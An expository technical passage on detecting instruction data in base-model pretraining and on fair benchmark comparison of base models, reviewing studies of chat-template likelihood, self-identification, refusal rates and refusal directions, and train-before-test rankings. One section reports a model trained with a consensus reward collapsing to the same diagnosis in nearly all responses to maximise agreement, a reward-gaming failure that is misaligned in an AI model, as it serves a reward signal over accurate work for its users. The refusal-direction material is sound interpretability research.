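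The result describes default behaviour and not ability, as the experiments by Hewitt and colleagues showed. It also depends heavily on the choice of requests. A model of ordinary web text will sometimes answer a factual question that ends in a question mark, because on the web the answer often appears right below the question. An instruction such as "Plan a week of vegetarian dinners for two" is more revealing, because fewer web pages contain such an instruction followed by a response that carries it out. A line break after the request can also make an answer more likely, so the tester should use exactly the same text, including spaces and line breaks, for every checkpoint.

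Comparisons between checkpoints of very different sizes are hard to interpret. A small model may repeat the request or drift off topic only because its ability is low, which can make it look like a model pretrained without instruction data. A large model may answer even without such data, because it can infer from the request alone that an answer is the most likely continuation.

### Thirty answers in two hundred

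Suppose a tester sends 200 different requests, takes one reply to each, and judges 30 replies to be assistant-like. The observed rate is 30/200, or 15%. Another 200 requests of the same kind would give a somewhat different number, and a confidence interval shows how much the rate could plausibly vary. The Wilson interval suits this purpose because it works reasonably well even when the rate is close to zero, as it often is for a clean baseline. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of replies and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two limits are

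[p + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p = 0.15 and n = 200. The first two terms add up to 0.1596, the term after the ± sign is 0.0504, and the denominator is 1.0192. The interval is therefore about 10.7% to 20.6%.

The calculation assumes that the replies are independent. Twenty replies to each of ten requests would also make 200, but they would contain much less information about requests in general, so the formula would give too narrow an interval.

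The interval accounts only for sampling error. The model's 30 answers (15%) could result from instruction data in mid-training, from ChatGPT conversations that people posted online, from FAQ pages, or from requests that happen to read like exam questions. To isolate the effect of instruction data, the tester needs to run the same requests on a control checkpoint, a similar model trained without such data.

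Suppose the first checkpoint gives 30 assistant-like replies in 200, or 15%, and the control gives 24 in 200, or 12%. The difference is three percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly −4 to +10, so the data are consistent with no difference. If the control gives only 4 in 200, the difference is 13 points, with an interval from roughly 8 to 19, and something about the first checkpoint clearly makes it answer more often. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 15% and 12%, the tester would need around 2,000 requests per checkpoint.

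The best control is usually an earlier checkpoint from the same training run, saved before the developer introduced instruction data. It has the same architecture and size, and most of the same training data. OLMo 3 offers such checkpoints, but its mid-training added mathematics, code and worked reasoning along with the instruction data, and any of these may have changed how often the model answers. An older model such as Pythia, trained on text from before ChatGPT, rules out ChatGPT's influence but differs from a modern checkpoint in nearly every other respect. Isolating the effect of instruction data would require two training runs that differ only in that data, which few people can afford.

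### The likelihood of the chat template

A model that trained on text in a chat template should find that template more predictable than one it has never seen. The tester can check this without generating anything. For each of N requests, the tester places the request in the model's own template and finds the probability of the markers that close the user's turn and open the reply. The tester then does the same with an invented template of similar length and structure, and averages the difference:

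D = (1/N) Σᵢ [log p(own markers | requestᵢ) − log p(invented markers | requestᵢ)]

With natural logarithms, D = 3 means the model's own markers are typically about 20 times as probable as the invented ones. If D is near zero, the model has probably not learned the template.

Special tokens complicate the comparison because a real marker is often a single token, while an invented one in ordinary text may take five, and each extra token lowers the total probability. Some vocabularies contain special tokens that the developer never used, and these make better invented markers. Scoring the same good answer after each template also avoids the problem, because the tokens being compared are identical. This method is more useful too, because it measures whether the template makes an answer more likely.

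The tester should also remove everything from the template except the markers. According to *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024), Qwen2.5's template includes the line "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", and Llama 3.1's gives a knowledge cutoff and the current date. These lines indicate that an AI is about to speak, whether or not the model has learned the markers.

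This test follows from how language models work, but no published study seems to have checked how well it detects instruction data. The nearest evidence is an informal observation by Kissane and colleagues, who were surprised that the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B had no trouble with Qwen's chat template. With Gemma's template, the base version of Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense, and they had to change the template before they could test the model.

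A high value of D doesn't prove that the developer added chats. Templates appear in documentation and public code, and several model families share nearly the same markers, so a model could learn them from the web. A low value is even weaker evidence that the developer added no instruction data, since OLMo 3's instruction data had no template. *FineInstructions* (2026) pretrained models on instruction-answer pairs marked only with the plain words "Instruction:" and "Answer:", and one of its two datasets contained about 300 billion tokens of such pairs. The tester should score a few plain formats as well.

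### Who is speaking

A checkpoint that calls itself an AI, or gives the name of a product, has learned something about chatbots. The tester asks "Who are you?" in several wordings and sorts the answers by whether the model claims to be an AI, a named product, or a person, with everything else in a fourth group. If the question has no context, a base model may continue with a line from a song or a novel. Putting the question in a dialogue between speakers called A and B usually makes an answer more likely without suggesting who is answering.

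The label "Assistant" already suggests an AI, and a product name in the prompt makes that explicit. The LessWrong post *What is the base model simulation of human AI assistant* prompted DeepSeek v3.1's base model with a sentence announcing a conversation between a human and Grok-5, Claude-5 or GPT-5, and sampled 50 completions for each name at temperature 1. Many were incoherent, and some turned into stories or excerpts from papers. In one coherent completion, GPT-5 said that as an AI language model it had no feelings. In another, set in Boston in 2017, GPT-5 claimed to be conscious. In a third, Grok-5 was talking to another language model, called Prometheus, instead of a human. The base model was writing characters to fit the prompt, so these replies can't show which identity it would give by default.

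Most recent work on self-identification concerns released assistants, but it suggests how to test a base checkpoint. *Who do LLMs self-identify as* put short identity questions to 190 models with no system prompt, the opening instruction that usually tells an assistant its name. About 60% gave a name other than their official one at least once, but the median model did so in under 1% of its answers, a rate that twenty samples would usually miss. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several Qwen models gave wrong names only when the prompt was in Chinese. The same post says that very early assistants nearly all called themselves ChatGPT, probably because the web contained no other example of an AI assistant.

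A checkpoint that calls itself Claude has not necessarily trained on Claude's conversations. *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* reports fine-tuning open models on answers to 1,000 everyday questions from models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, after removing every answer that mentioned a model or a company. The fine-tuned models often began to identify as GPT or Claude anyway. Models can apparently pick up the name along with the style, so a checkpoint's claim to be Claude doesn't prove that its training data contained an assistant calling itself Claude. The claim could still be a sign of synthetic text from Claude, but it could also come from ordinary web pages about Claude.

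### Refusals

A common view in 2024 was that refusals are the clearest sign of assistant training, since a model that merely continues web text would be unlikely to turn down a request. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) stated that base models do not refuse harmful requests.

Kissane and colleagues tested this claim later the same year on the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, using Vicuna 7B, a fine-tuned LLaMA 1, as the third chat model. Each model received 100 harmful instructions from the public JailbreakBench set and replied using greedy decoding. The researchers prompted the Qwen base model with its ordinary chat template, the Gemma base model with the altered one, and LLaMA 1 with only the labels "USER" and "ASSISTANT". They left out Vicuna's usual system prompt, which describes a helpful and polite AI, because it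 would have told the base model how to behave. A reply counted as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI".

On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests, so the base models refused selectively. Many of the refusals from the Qwen and Gemma base models read like a chat model's.

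The researchers then looked at whether base and chat versions refuse in the same way internally. For each token, every layer of a model computes a long list of numbers, called activations. The refusal direction r is the average difference between the activations h on harmful and on harmless instructions:

r = mean(h on harmful instructions) − mean(h on harmless instructions)

Kissane and colleagues computed the refusal direction r from 32 pairs of instructions, once in each base model and once in its chat version. Adding a multiple of either version of r to a base model's activations made it refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, but also harmless ones. A further experiment suggested that the Qwen and Gemma base models' own refusals depend on this direction, and they concluded that post-training had strengthened a mechanism these two models already had. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated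 by a Single Direction* had found that base models' activations, too, had high similarity to the chat model's refusal direction on harmful prompts and low similarity on harmless ones.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), however, found that the refusal direction in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B has very little similarity to the one in its chat version. When the researchers added the base model's direction to the chat model's activations on harmless requests, the chat model refused 8% of them, compared with 100% when they added its own direction. They report the same conclusion for Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, two of the models Kissane and colleagues tested in 2024. Both findings can be right, because Kissane and colleagues moved the chat model's direction into the base model, while the later study did the reverse. Base and chat versions share something that can trigger refusals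 in the base model, but post-training seems to add or change enough that the base model's direction no longer has much effect in the chat model.

#### The control from before ChatGPT

Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 both came out after ChatGPT, so their refusals could be copied from it. LLaMA 1 served as the control because all its web data dates from before November 2022, and its other sources, such as books and code, were unlikely to contain refusals in ChatGPT's style. It still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, unlike Vicuna's long, moralising ones. The experiment that had linked refusals to a single direction in Qwen and Gemma failed in LLaMA 1's base version. Adding the base model's own direction often produced what the researchers call an "incompetent refusal", in which the model says that it doesn't understand or can't help.

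LLaMA 1, which had no ChatGPT text in its training data, refused about as often as the three-model average, so the refusal rate alone can't show that a checkpoint has seen instruction data. The wording of the refusals and the mechanism behind them may be better indicators, but the evidence for this comes from a single control. LLaMA 1 is also weaker and sometimes just repeated the instruction, and Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that its lower ability could explain the differences.

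#### The objection about instruction data

Readers of the post questioned whether the models were really base models. One suspected that the developers had done some safety fine-tuning before release, and suggested testing Pythia, whose training data is public. Others pointed to the synthetic text and instruction data in Qwen2's pretraining, and thought the same was probably true of Qwen 1.5. Gemma 2's developers had filtered its pretraining data to reduce unsafe text, and one commenter guessed that this caused Gemma's refusals. The commenter withdrew the comment because LLaMA 1 also refused, but still thought that filtering and text from ChatGPT could explain why newer base models refuse more eloquently.

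In a follow-up test, Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only the labels "User" and "Assistant". With Vicuna's system prompt added, the same model refused 100%, often by claiming it was unable to comply. One commenter suggested that assistants in ordinary writing turn down harmful instructions, so a model predicting an assistant's next line will predict refusals. Another added that a "henchman" would probably refuse less often.

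The objection is serious for Qwen and Gemma. It means their refusals can't be attributed to ordinary web text, and the refusal direction they share with their chat versions may have come from assistant-like pretraining data. But LLaMA 1 and Pythia show that a base model can refuse without such data, at least when the prompt introduces an assistant.

#### Newer measurements

Later studies confirm that base models refuse harmful requests, though at widely varying rates. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on BeaverTails, another set of harmful requests. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) found little refusal in the base version of OLMo 2 1B, while all its post-trained checkpoints refused nearly all of 60 harmful prompts.

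| Base model | Source | Harmful requests refused by the base model | Refused by the chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B | Kissane and colleagues | 48% | 90% |
| Pythia 12B | Comment on the same post | 13% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* | 21% | 98% |
| Llama 3 8B | Yu and colleagues | 48% | not reported |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yu and colleagues | 35% | not reported |
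| Mistral 7B v0.1 | Yu and colleagues | 16% | not reported |

The two Llama models are closely related and come from the same developer, yet one refused 48% of requests and the other 21%. The studies used different requests, which probably explains much of the gap. Refusal rates from different studies therefore shouldn't be ranked against each other, and a checkpoint and its control need the same requests, prompt format and scoring.

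The scoring method also affects the result. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compared a detector of explicit refusals with Llama Guard, a model that classifies replies as safe or unsafe. They disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 replies to harmful requests, and in 92% of those cases Llama Guard classified a reply as safe although it contained no explicit refusal. A base model can produce such a reply by responding with gibberish or changing the subject. A low refusal rate also doesn't show that a model has had no post-training. The same study excluded the chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 because it refused only 16% to 18% of harmful prompts, a lower rate than several of the base models in the table.

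*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives better evidence that pretraining data can change how a base model handles harmful text. It compares models pretrained for the study with and without added passages of reflection on safety, all tested before any fine-tuning. Attempts to draw out harmful text succeeded 9.89% of the time with the ordinary model, and 2.92% and 1.01% with models trained on two versions of the safety data. Because the ordinary model serves as a comparison, it is reasonable to credit the added data for the difference. However, the study measured harmful output, not refusal, and the added passages were designed for safety, so the result doesn't show how much effect ordinary instruction data would have.

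### When in training the behaviour appears

Running these tests on successive checkpoints from one training run would show when assistant-like behaviour appears. A jump in direct answers during mid-training would probably be due to the new data in that stage, while a steady rise from the start would more likely be due to ordinary text and growing ability. Nobody seems to have published such measurements of instruction following across a whole pretraining run.

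The closest study concerns character traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) searches 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B for activation directions that correspond to being evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous. Early checkpoints can't follow an instruction to play a character, so the researchers described a character called Alex in the third person and had the model continue the story. They subtracted the average activations for the opposite trait from those for the trait, then added the difference during generation to see whether the trait became stronger.

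Usable trait directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens, and directions from these early checkpoints also worked in the finished chat model. The direction for evil reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the direction for humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The method needs fluent text, so some directions may have formed before it could detect them.

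OLMo 3 received its deliberately added instruction data only in mid-training, trillions of tokens later. A base model can therefore contain directions for traits that matter in an assistant without having seen such data, so finding them in a checkpoint is not evidence of contamination. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses related methods to look for the assistant's character. But a model that has a direction for sycophancy may not yet answer a bare request, and instruction following could appear much later than the traits.

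Fine-tuning experiments suggest that instruction following can appear quickly. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on programming instruction data and tested it at intervals. A small amount of data was enough for the model to follow instructions, and further training mostly changed its performance on other tasks. The developers of this model family add instruction data to pretraining, so the model may have already learned much of this behavior before fine-tuning. Repeating the experiment on an OLMo 3 checkpoint saved before mid-training would show whether a model with less exposure to instruction data learns as fast.

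## Comparing base models fairly on benchmarks

Instruction data in pretraining can raise a base model's benchmark scores by giving it practice with the kind of task being tested. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured this effect across 56 base models. Its remedy is to train all the models on the test task before testing them.

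### Knowing an answer and giving it in the required form

MMLU, one of the most influential benchmarks of 2022 to 2024, tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions. The scoring software gives the model a question with four options lettered A to D, and takes the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and option C is Canberra. A model may have learned that Canberra is the capital and still give the highest probability to A, because few of its training texts use a letter to stand for an answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that small models have a particularly strong bias towards A.

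An MMLU prompt normally includes five solved questions to show the format, but some models can't learn the task from so few examples. They then score about 25%, the same as random guessing, however much they have learned about the subject. Instruction data often contains thousands of questions with lettered options. A model can learn from them how to connect an answer to its letter, and its MMLU score can jump even if it has learned few new facts about law or chemistry.

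A cloze evaluation leaves out the answer letters. The software shows the model only the question and compares the probabilities of the four answers written out in full. The model that has learned about Canberra is now much more likely to be marked correct.

Output format also affects scores on math benchmarks. For GSM8K, the model has to write out a solution and end with a number that the scoring software can extract. The OLMo 3 trial model that emitted chat markers scored 0 mainly because the software couldn't parse its answers.

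*Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2024) raised a related concern about few-shot tests. It tested 12 models, from early GPT-3 to Vicuna, on 16 classification datasets and checked whether each model beat a baseline of always giving the most common label. Models beat this baseline more often on datasets released before their training data was collected than on later ones. When a task's examples could not have been in their training data, models rarely beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin. The later datasets did not appear to be harder, since the accuracy of an ordinary fine-tuned model showed no trend with release date.

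Li and Flanigan consider training on a task to be contamination, because a "few-shot" score is supposed to show what a model can do with only a few examples. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and distinguish it from test leakage. They compare it to training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained this way were better prepared. The organisers did not prohibit it, and other athletes took it up.

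### Older and newer models at equal compute

The 56 models have between 70 million and 70 billion weights. Hugging Face's leaderboard listed all of them as "pretrained", and the researchers checked that no model's technical report mentioned fine-tuning. All 56 therefore count as base models by the stage criterion.

The researchers divided the models into those from before November 2023 and those from after. At about that time, technical reports began to mention practices that amount to training on the test task. The developers of Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo included instruction data in pretraining, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their data to resemble question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixes for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by testing them on benchmarks, which can favour the same kind of text, though less directly.

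Newer models are often trained with more computing power, so a plain comparison of old and new would be unfair. The researchers estimated each model's pretraining compute as 6 × weights × training tokens. For Llama 2 7B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, this gives about 8.4 × 10²² arithmetic operations. They then fitted this equation to the scores on each benchmark:

A = α·max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

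- A is the model's accuracy, and C is its pretraining compute.
- r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU and practically zero on GSM8K.
- c_e is the point on the log-compute scale where models start to do better than guessing. Below it, the max term is zero.
- α is the gain in accuracy for each further unit of log C.
- N is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one.
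- θ is therefore the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same compute.
- ε is the error left over.

Newer models had an advantage of 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Both differences were statistically significant in a calculation that treated models from the same family as related rather than independent.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same task data. For multiple choice, they used the practice set distributed with MMLU, which has about 100,000 questions (roughly 30 million tokens) from the training sets of other benchmarks. For mathematics, they combined two public collections, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math, into about 600,000 worked problems (200 million tokens). They trained each model for three passes over its data.

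After this fine-tuning, the gap was half a point on each benchmark, and neither difference was significant. On MMLU, the newer models were now slightly behind. The older models had gained far more, and some went from guessing to scoring well above chance. The newer models gained little, as one would expect if they had already been trained on the task during pretraining.

The equation uses a model's date as a stand-in for its training data, which is usually secret. Some newer models may have had little practice on the task, and some older ones may have had a lot. The researchers moved the dividing line to September 2023 and to January 2024 and got similar results. They also considered whether the fine-tuning settings favored the older models. When they gave each newer model the best of five learning rates and left the older models' settings alone, the newer models moved only from half a point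 behind on MMLU to half a point ahead.

Pythia's training corpus probably contained very little task data, Llama 2's web pages may have contained more, and Qwen 1.5's developers deliberately added instruction data. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 was the best of the three families at every level of compute, and no Pythia model did better than guessing. After fine-tuning, all three improved with compute at about the same rate, and none was clearly ahead. Users of Hugging Face's leaderboard who found Qwen's base scores suspiciously high were right that those scores weren't comparable with the others, at least for this generation of models. Across all 56 models, fine-tuning moved a model 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking on average, and by up to 16.

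Small models are especially hard to compare without fine-tuning, because many of them score at chance. Older models began to score above chance on MMLU at around 10²² pretraining operations, about the compute of Pythia 6.9B. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they began to do so at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly the compute of Pythia 410M. A researcher who finds that two small checkpoints both score 25% may therefore be missing a real difference between them.

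### Recreating the gap on purpose

If training on task data explains the gap between newer and older models, giving that training to only some of the older models should produce a similar gap. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues copied the larger of the older models, fine-tuned the copies for one pass through the task data, and compared them with the originals. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. These gaps are slightly larger than those between newer and older models, perhaps because all the copies, but only some of the newer models, had been trained on task data. When they then fine-tuned both groups on the same data, the gaps fell to 0.6 points.

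They also changed the format of two other benchmarks. ARC Challenge contains school-level questions, and HellaSwag tests common sense by offering several continuations of a passage. Both normally use cloze scoring, under which the newer models had no significant advantage. When the researchers rewrote the same items in MMLU's lettered format, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Fine-tuning all the models on MMLU's practice set, which was not designed for either benchmark, removed most of this lead. Switching MMLU itself to cloze scoring reduced the newer models' lead there to a statistically insignificant 0.8 points.

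These results are difficult to explain by test leakage. Memorising MMLU's answers would not explain why a model does better on ARC when the answer options are given letters. The format experiment is the strongest evidence in the study because it keeps the questions the same and doesn't rely on fine-tuning.

On newer benchmarks, equal practice helped less consistently. The table gives the size of each gap in percentage points, whichever group was ahead.

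| Benchmark and groups compared | Gap before equal fine-tuning | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, newer and older models | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K, newer and older models | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, fine-tuned copies and older models | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| GSM8K, fine-tuned copies and older models | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| ARC with lettered options, newer and older models | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag with lettered options, newer and older models | 11.4 | 0.9 |
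| GPQA (expert-level science), newer and older models | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR (multistep reasoning), newer and older models | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks), newer and older models | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU Pro (harder, with ten options), newer and older models | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 (hard mathematics), newer and older models | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The remaining gaps on MMLU Pro and MATH Level 5 were statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that their practice data didn't match these tests well enough. Most of its questions had four options, so models got little practice in answering "F" or "G". When they cut MMLU Pro down to four options, the gap after fine-tuning was 1.6 points and no longer significant. That supports their explanation for MMLU Pro, but for MATH Level 5 they only suggest that the answers contain much more mathematical typesetting than the practice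 problems did. The newer models may also have been somewhat better at hard mathematics.

The most recent of these models date from the first half of 2024, and labs have since added far more reasoning and instruction text to mid-training. The half-point gaps therefore don't show how two base models from 2026 compare. The study remains useful for its method and for its finding that a 19-point gap between base models can disappear after a small amount of additional training.

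### When practice is a real improvement

One objection is that a model trained on 600,000 worked mathematics problems has probably learned some mathematics along with the answer format. If so, the newer models' lead on GSM8K at least partly reflected greater mathematical skill, and the fine-tuning removed the lead by teaching the older models the same skill.

For MMLU, the cloze results show that the newer models' advantage came mainly from the lettered format. GSM8K has no comparable test, because writing out the solution is itself the skill being measured, so the newer models' lead there may be real. Even so, 200 million tokens of public data were enough to give the older models the same ability. An advantage so easy to reproduce is a poor reason to choose one base model over another for someone who will train the model further, but it may be a very good reason for someone who will use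 the model as released.

Another test of the objection is whether practice helps on tasks the developer didn't target. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tested this by selecting web pages for their similarity to benchmark questions. The method converted questions from the benchmarks' training sets and a sample of web pages into vectors, ranked the pages by similarity to each question, and scored each page by its best rank for any question. A small classifier trained on these scores then selected the top 10% of a much larger corpus.

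One set of target benchmarks, called Core, contained ten common tests, including MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. Another set, Noncore, contained 39 others. The table shows the average scores of models with 7 billion weights, each trained on 1.4 trillion tokens selected from the same web corpus.

| How the pages were selected | Core score | Noncore score |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to Core questions | 66.5 | 44.2 |
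| Similar to Noncore questions | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| An existing general quality filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

Selecting pages for the Core tests raised the Core score but lowered the Noncore score, which suggests that the gain was not a general improvement. Selecting pages for 39 varied benchmarks did not lower performance on ten untargeted benchmarks, and performance on those ten improved as the researchers added more targets. Practice on a wide range of tasks therefore seems to build useful ability, while practice on a few popular tests seems to weaken other skills.

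The experiment also shows that a developer can train on the test task without using instruction data. The selected pages were ordinary web text, and even the top-ranked ones were only moderately similar to benchmark questions. So a baseline trained without instruction data can still have an advantage on benchmarks that were used to select its data.

Size may change how much practice matters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes annealing models on the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, which is about as direct as training on the test task can be without test leakage. The model with 8 billion weights improved on both benchmarks, but the effect on the one with 405 billion was negligible. The larger model may have been able to learn what it needed from the examples in the prompt, or it may have already seen enough similar problems in its main pretraining. The 56-model study can't be used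 to test these explanations, because none of its models has more than 70 billion weights. Untreated scores may be less misleading for comparing two very large base models than for comparing small ones, but a single experiment on one model family is weak evidence for this.

### Rankings after equal training

Benchmarks often rank the same models differently, even when they are supposed to test the same skill. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) examined whether models' unequal practice on the tasks causes much of this disagreement. They used 61 base and chat models with up to 14 billion parameters, and 24 benchmarks that came with training data. They fine-tuned each model on each benchmark's training set at three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions, which gave them 1,464 fine-tuned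 models.

To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's τ, which looks at every possible pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

A Kendall's τ of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically, and 0 means that they agree on half the pairs of models. The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 without fine-tuning to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks disagreed on average about 24% of the pairs of models before fine-tuning and about 12% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

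Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a ranking of models by their potential rather than their performance out of the box. They recommend this ranking for choosing a model to adapt, and direct testing for judging whether a model is ready to use as is.

Fine-tuning might make the rankings agree more without making them more accurate, because it could erase real strengths that set the models apart. The researchers checked for this with a measurement that involves no benchmark tasks and no fine-tuning. They collected encyclopedia articles, forum posts and research papers from 2025, after the release of all the models, and measured how well each model predicted the text in bits per byte. This is the pretraining loss converted to a unit that doesn't depend on the model's vocabulary, so the model with the lower figure predicts the text better.

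For base models, the ranking by bits per byte before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after it (average τ = 0.78). The fine-tuning could not have influenced the first ranking, so it probably didn't create the order in the second. For chat models the agreement was only 0.51, because post-training tends to improve benchmark scores and worsen the prediction of ordinary text. A base model pretrained on a lot of instruction data might show some of the same distortion, but Zhang and colleagues didn't separate such models from the rest.

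Equal training may, however, hide some of the models' individual strengths. After fine-tuning, a single underlying factor, which rises with pretraining compute, accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%. The researchers think much of the earlier variation came from unequal exposure to the tasks. This is plausible, but someone who wants a model that is good at medicine without further training may care about the differences that equal training removes.

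The method also needs training data, which many newer benchmarks don't provide. The researchers considered only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples and dropped six of those because of anomalies, such as fine-tuning that failed to help more than a fifth of the models.

### Practice without a training set

When a benchmark has no training set, the tester has to find a substitute, and the choice of substitute can change the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 1,000 examples from each of four public reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by over 16% depending on the fine-tuning dataset. They also point out that MMLU's official practice set consists largely of reading comprehension, while the benchmark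 tests general knowledge.

Their alternative uses reinforcement learning on the benchmark itself and needs only one question with a known answer. The procedure has two stages:

1. The model repeatedly attempts the one labelled question and receives a reward for correct answers. This teaches it the form of the task.
2. The model then works through the benchmark's questions without access to their answers. It writes 32 responses to each question, and the most common final answer serves as the presumed correct one. Responses that agree with it earn a reward.

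The second stage assumes that the model is right more often than it makes any one mistake. That assumption can fail badly if the model doesn't yet understand the task. Wang and Heckel tried the second stage alone with Qwen2.5-1.5B on a medical benchmark, where the model diagnoses patients from their records. The model ended up diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, because perfect agreement earned the full reward, and its accuracy was 25.0%. Training didn't collapse this way when the labelled example came first.

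The complete procedure made rankings more consistent, much as fine-tuning had. The correlation between models' results on GSM8K and on MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Changing the labelled example altered the MATH500 score by less than 1%. On the medical benchmark, the small model Gemma-3-1B scored 21.9% when tested directly, which is below random guessing, and 42.3% with the procedure. Its original score therefore reflected its handling of the format more than its medical knowledge.

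A model trained on the test questions, even without the answers, might adapt to those particular questions in a way that doesn't carry over to others. To check, the researchers trained several models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. Scores on the unseen half were only slightly lower. This is reassuring for mathematics, where many problems resemble each other, but less so for a benchmark of unrelated facts.

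The method works for fewer tasks than fine-tuning because it requires answers that can be compared and counted. It suits numbers and multiple choice but not computer programs, since two correct programs may look different. It can also reinforce a mistake that a model makes consistently. The same treatment could then help one model more than another, because the model that is more often right at the start gets better rewards.

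A common objection to training models before testing them is that it takes too much computing time. Wang and Heckel took 19 minutes to test Qwen3-0.6B directly on GSM8K. Testing with their method took 6.6 times as long, and testing after fine-tuning took about 32 times as long, partly because they fine-tuned on the same two mathematics collections as the 56-model study. A smaller practice set would take much less time, but might correct the results less completely.

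### A procedure for two base models

Suppose a researcher must choose between two base models, X and Y, and suspects that X was pretrained on more instruction data. The studies suggest the following steps.

1. **Decide what the comparison is for.** If the researcher will use the model exactly as released, the direct score under the intended prompt is the right measure, and the remaining steps only help to explain it. If further training will follow, the score after equal practice matters more.
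2. **Compare the training conditions.** The researcher estimates each model's compute from its weights and tokens, and looks in the technical reports for instruction data and for benchmarks that guided the choice of pretraining data. X may be better simply because it had ten times the compute, which is a real advantage but says little about the quality of its data.
3. **Test both models directly in more than one format.** Both models get the same questions and the same solved examples. For a knowledge test, the researcher runs lettered and cloze versions. A lead that appears only with letters is mostly a lead in answering lettered questions.
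4. **Give both models the same practice.** The data should match the task's format, including the number of options, and must not contain test items. Each model gets the same number of learning rates to try, and the researcher selects among them on validation questions, because a setting that suits X may damage Y.
5. **Continue until practice stops helping.** Equal amounts of data do not put the models on an equal footing if Y is still improving quickly when the training ends. The researcher can test at intervals and stop when both curves have levelled off.
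6. **Repeat with different practice data.** If X leads after one dataset and Y after another, the comparison has not identified a better model. Where no suitable data exists, test-time reinforcement learning is an option for tasks with short, checkable answers.
7. **Report the scores before and after practice.** The first pair describes the models as released and the second pair their potential. Publishing only one of them would hide either the effect of practice or the performance that users will actually get.

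As an invented example, suppose that X answers 62% of 1,000 questions correctly before practice and Y answers 54%. After practice, X scores 66% and Y 65%. With p₁ and p₂ for the two accuracies and n for the number of questions, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96·√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Before practice, the difference is 8 points, give or take 4.3, so X is clearly ahead. After practice, it is 1 point, give or take 4.2, which is too small to show which model is better. The formula treats the two sets of answers as independent, but both models answered the same questions. A paired comparison, which uses only the questions where their results differ, would usually give a narrower interval. Neither calculation accounts for randomness in fine-tuning, so if the remaining gap is small, the researcher should fine-tune each model several times with different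 random seeds.

Fine-tuning models before testing them is more practical when comparing two models than 56. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 H100 GPU hours to fine-tune their 56 models, compared with about 400 to test them. Fine-tuning on both kinds of practice data took an average of roughly 180 hours per model, and much less for the small ones. Zhang and colleagues used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights. They argue that their approach also offsets some of the added compute because consistent rankings make fewer benchmarks necessary.

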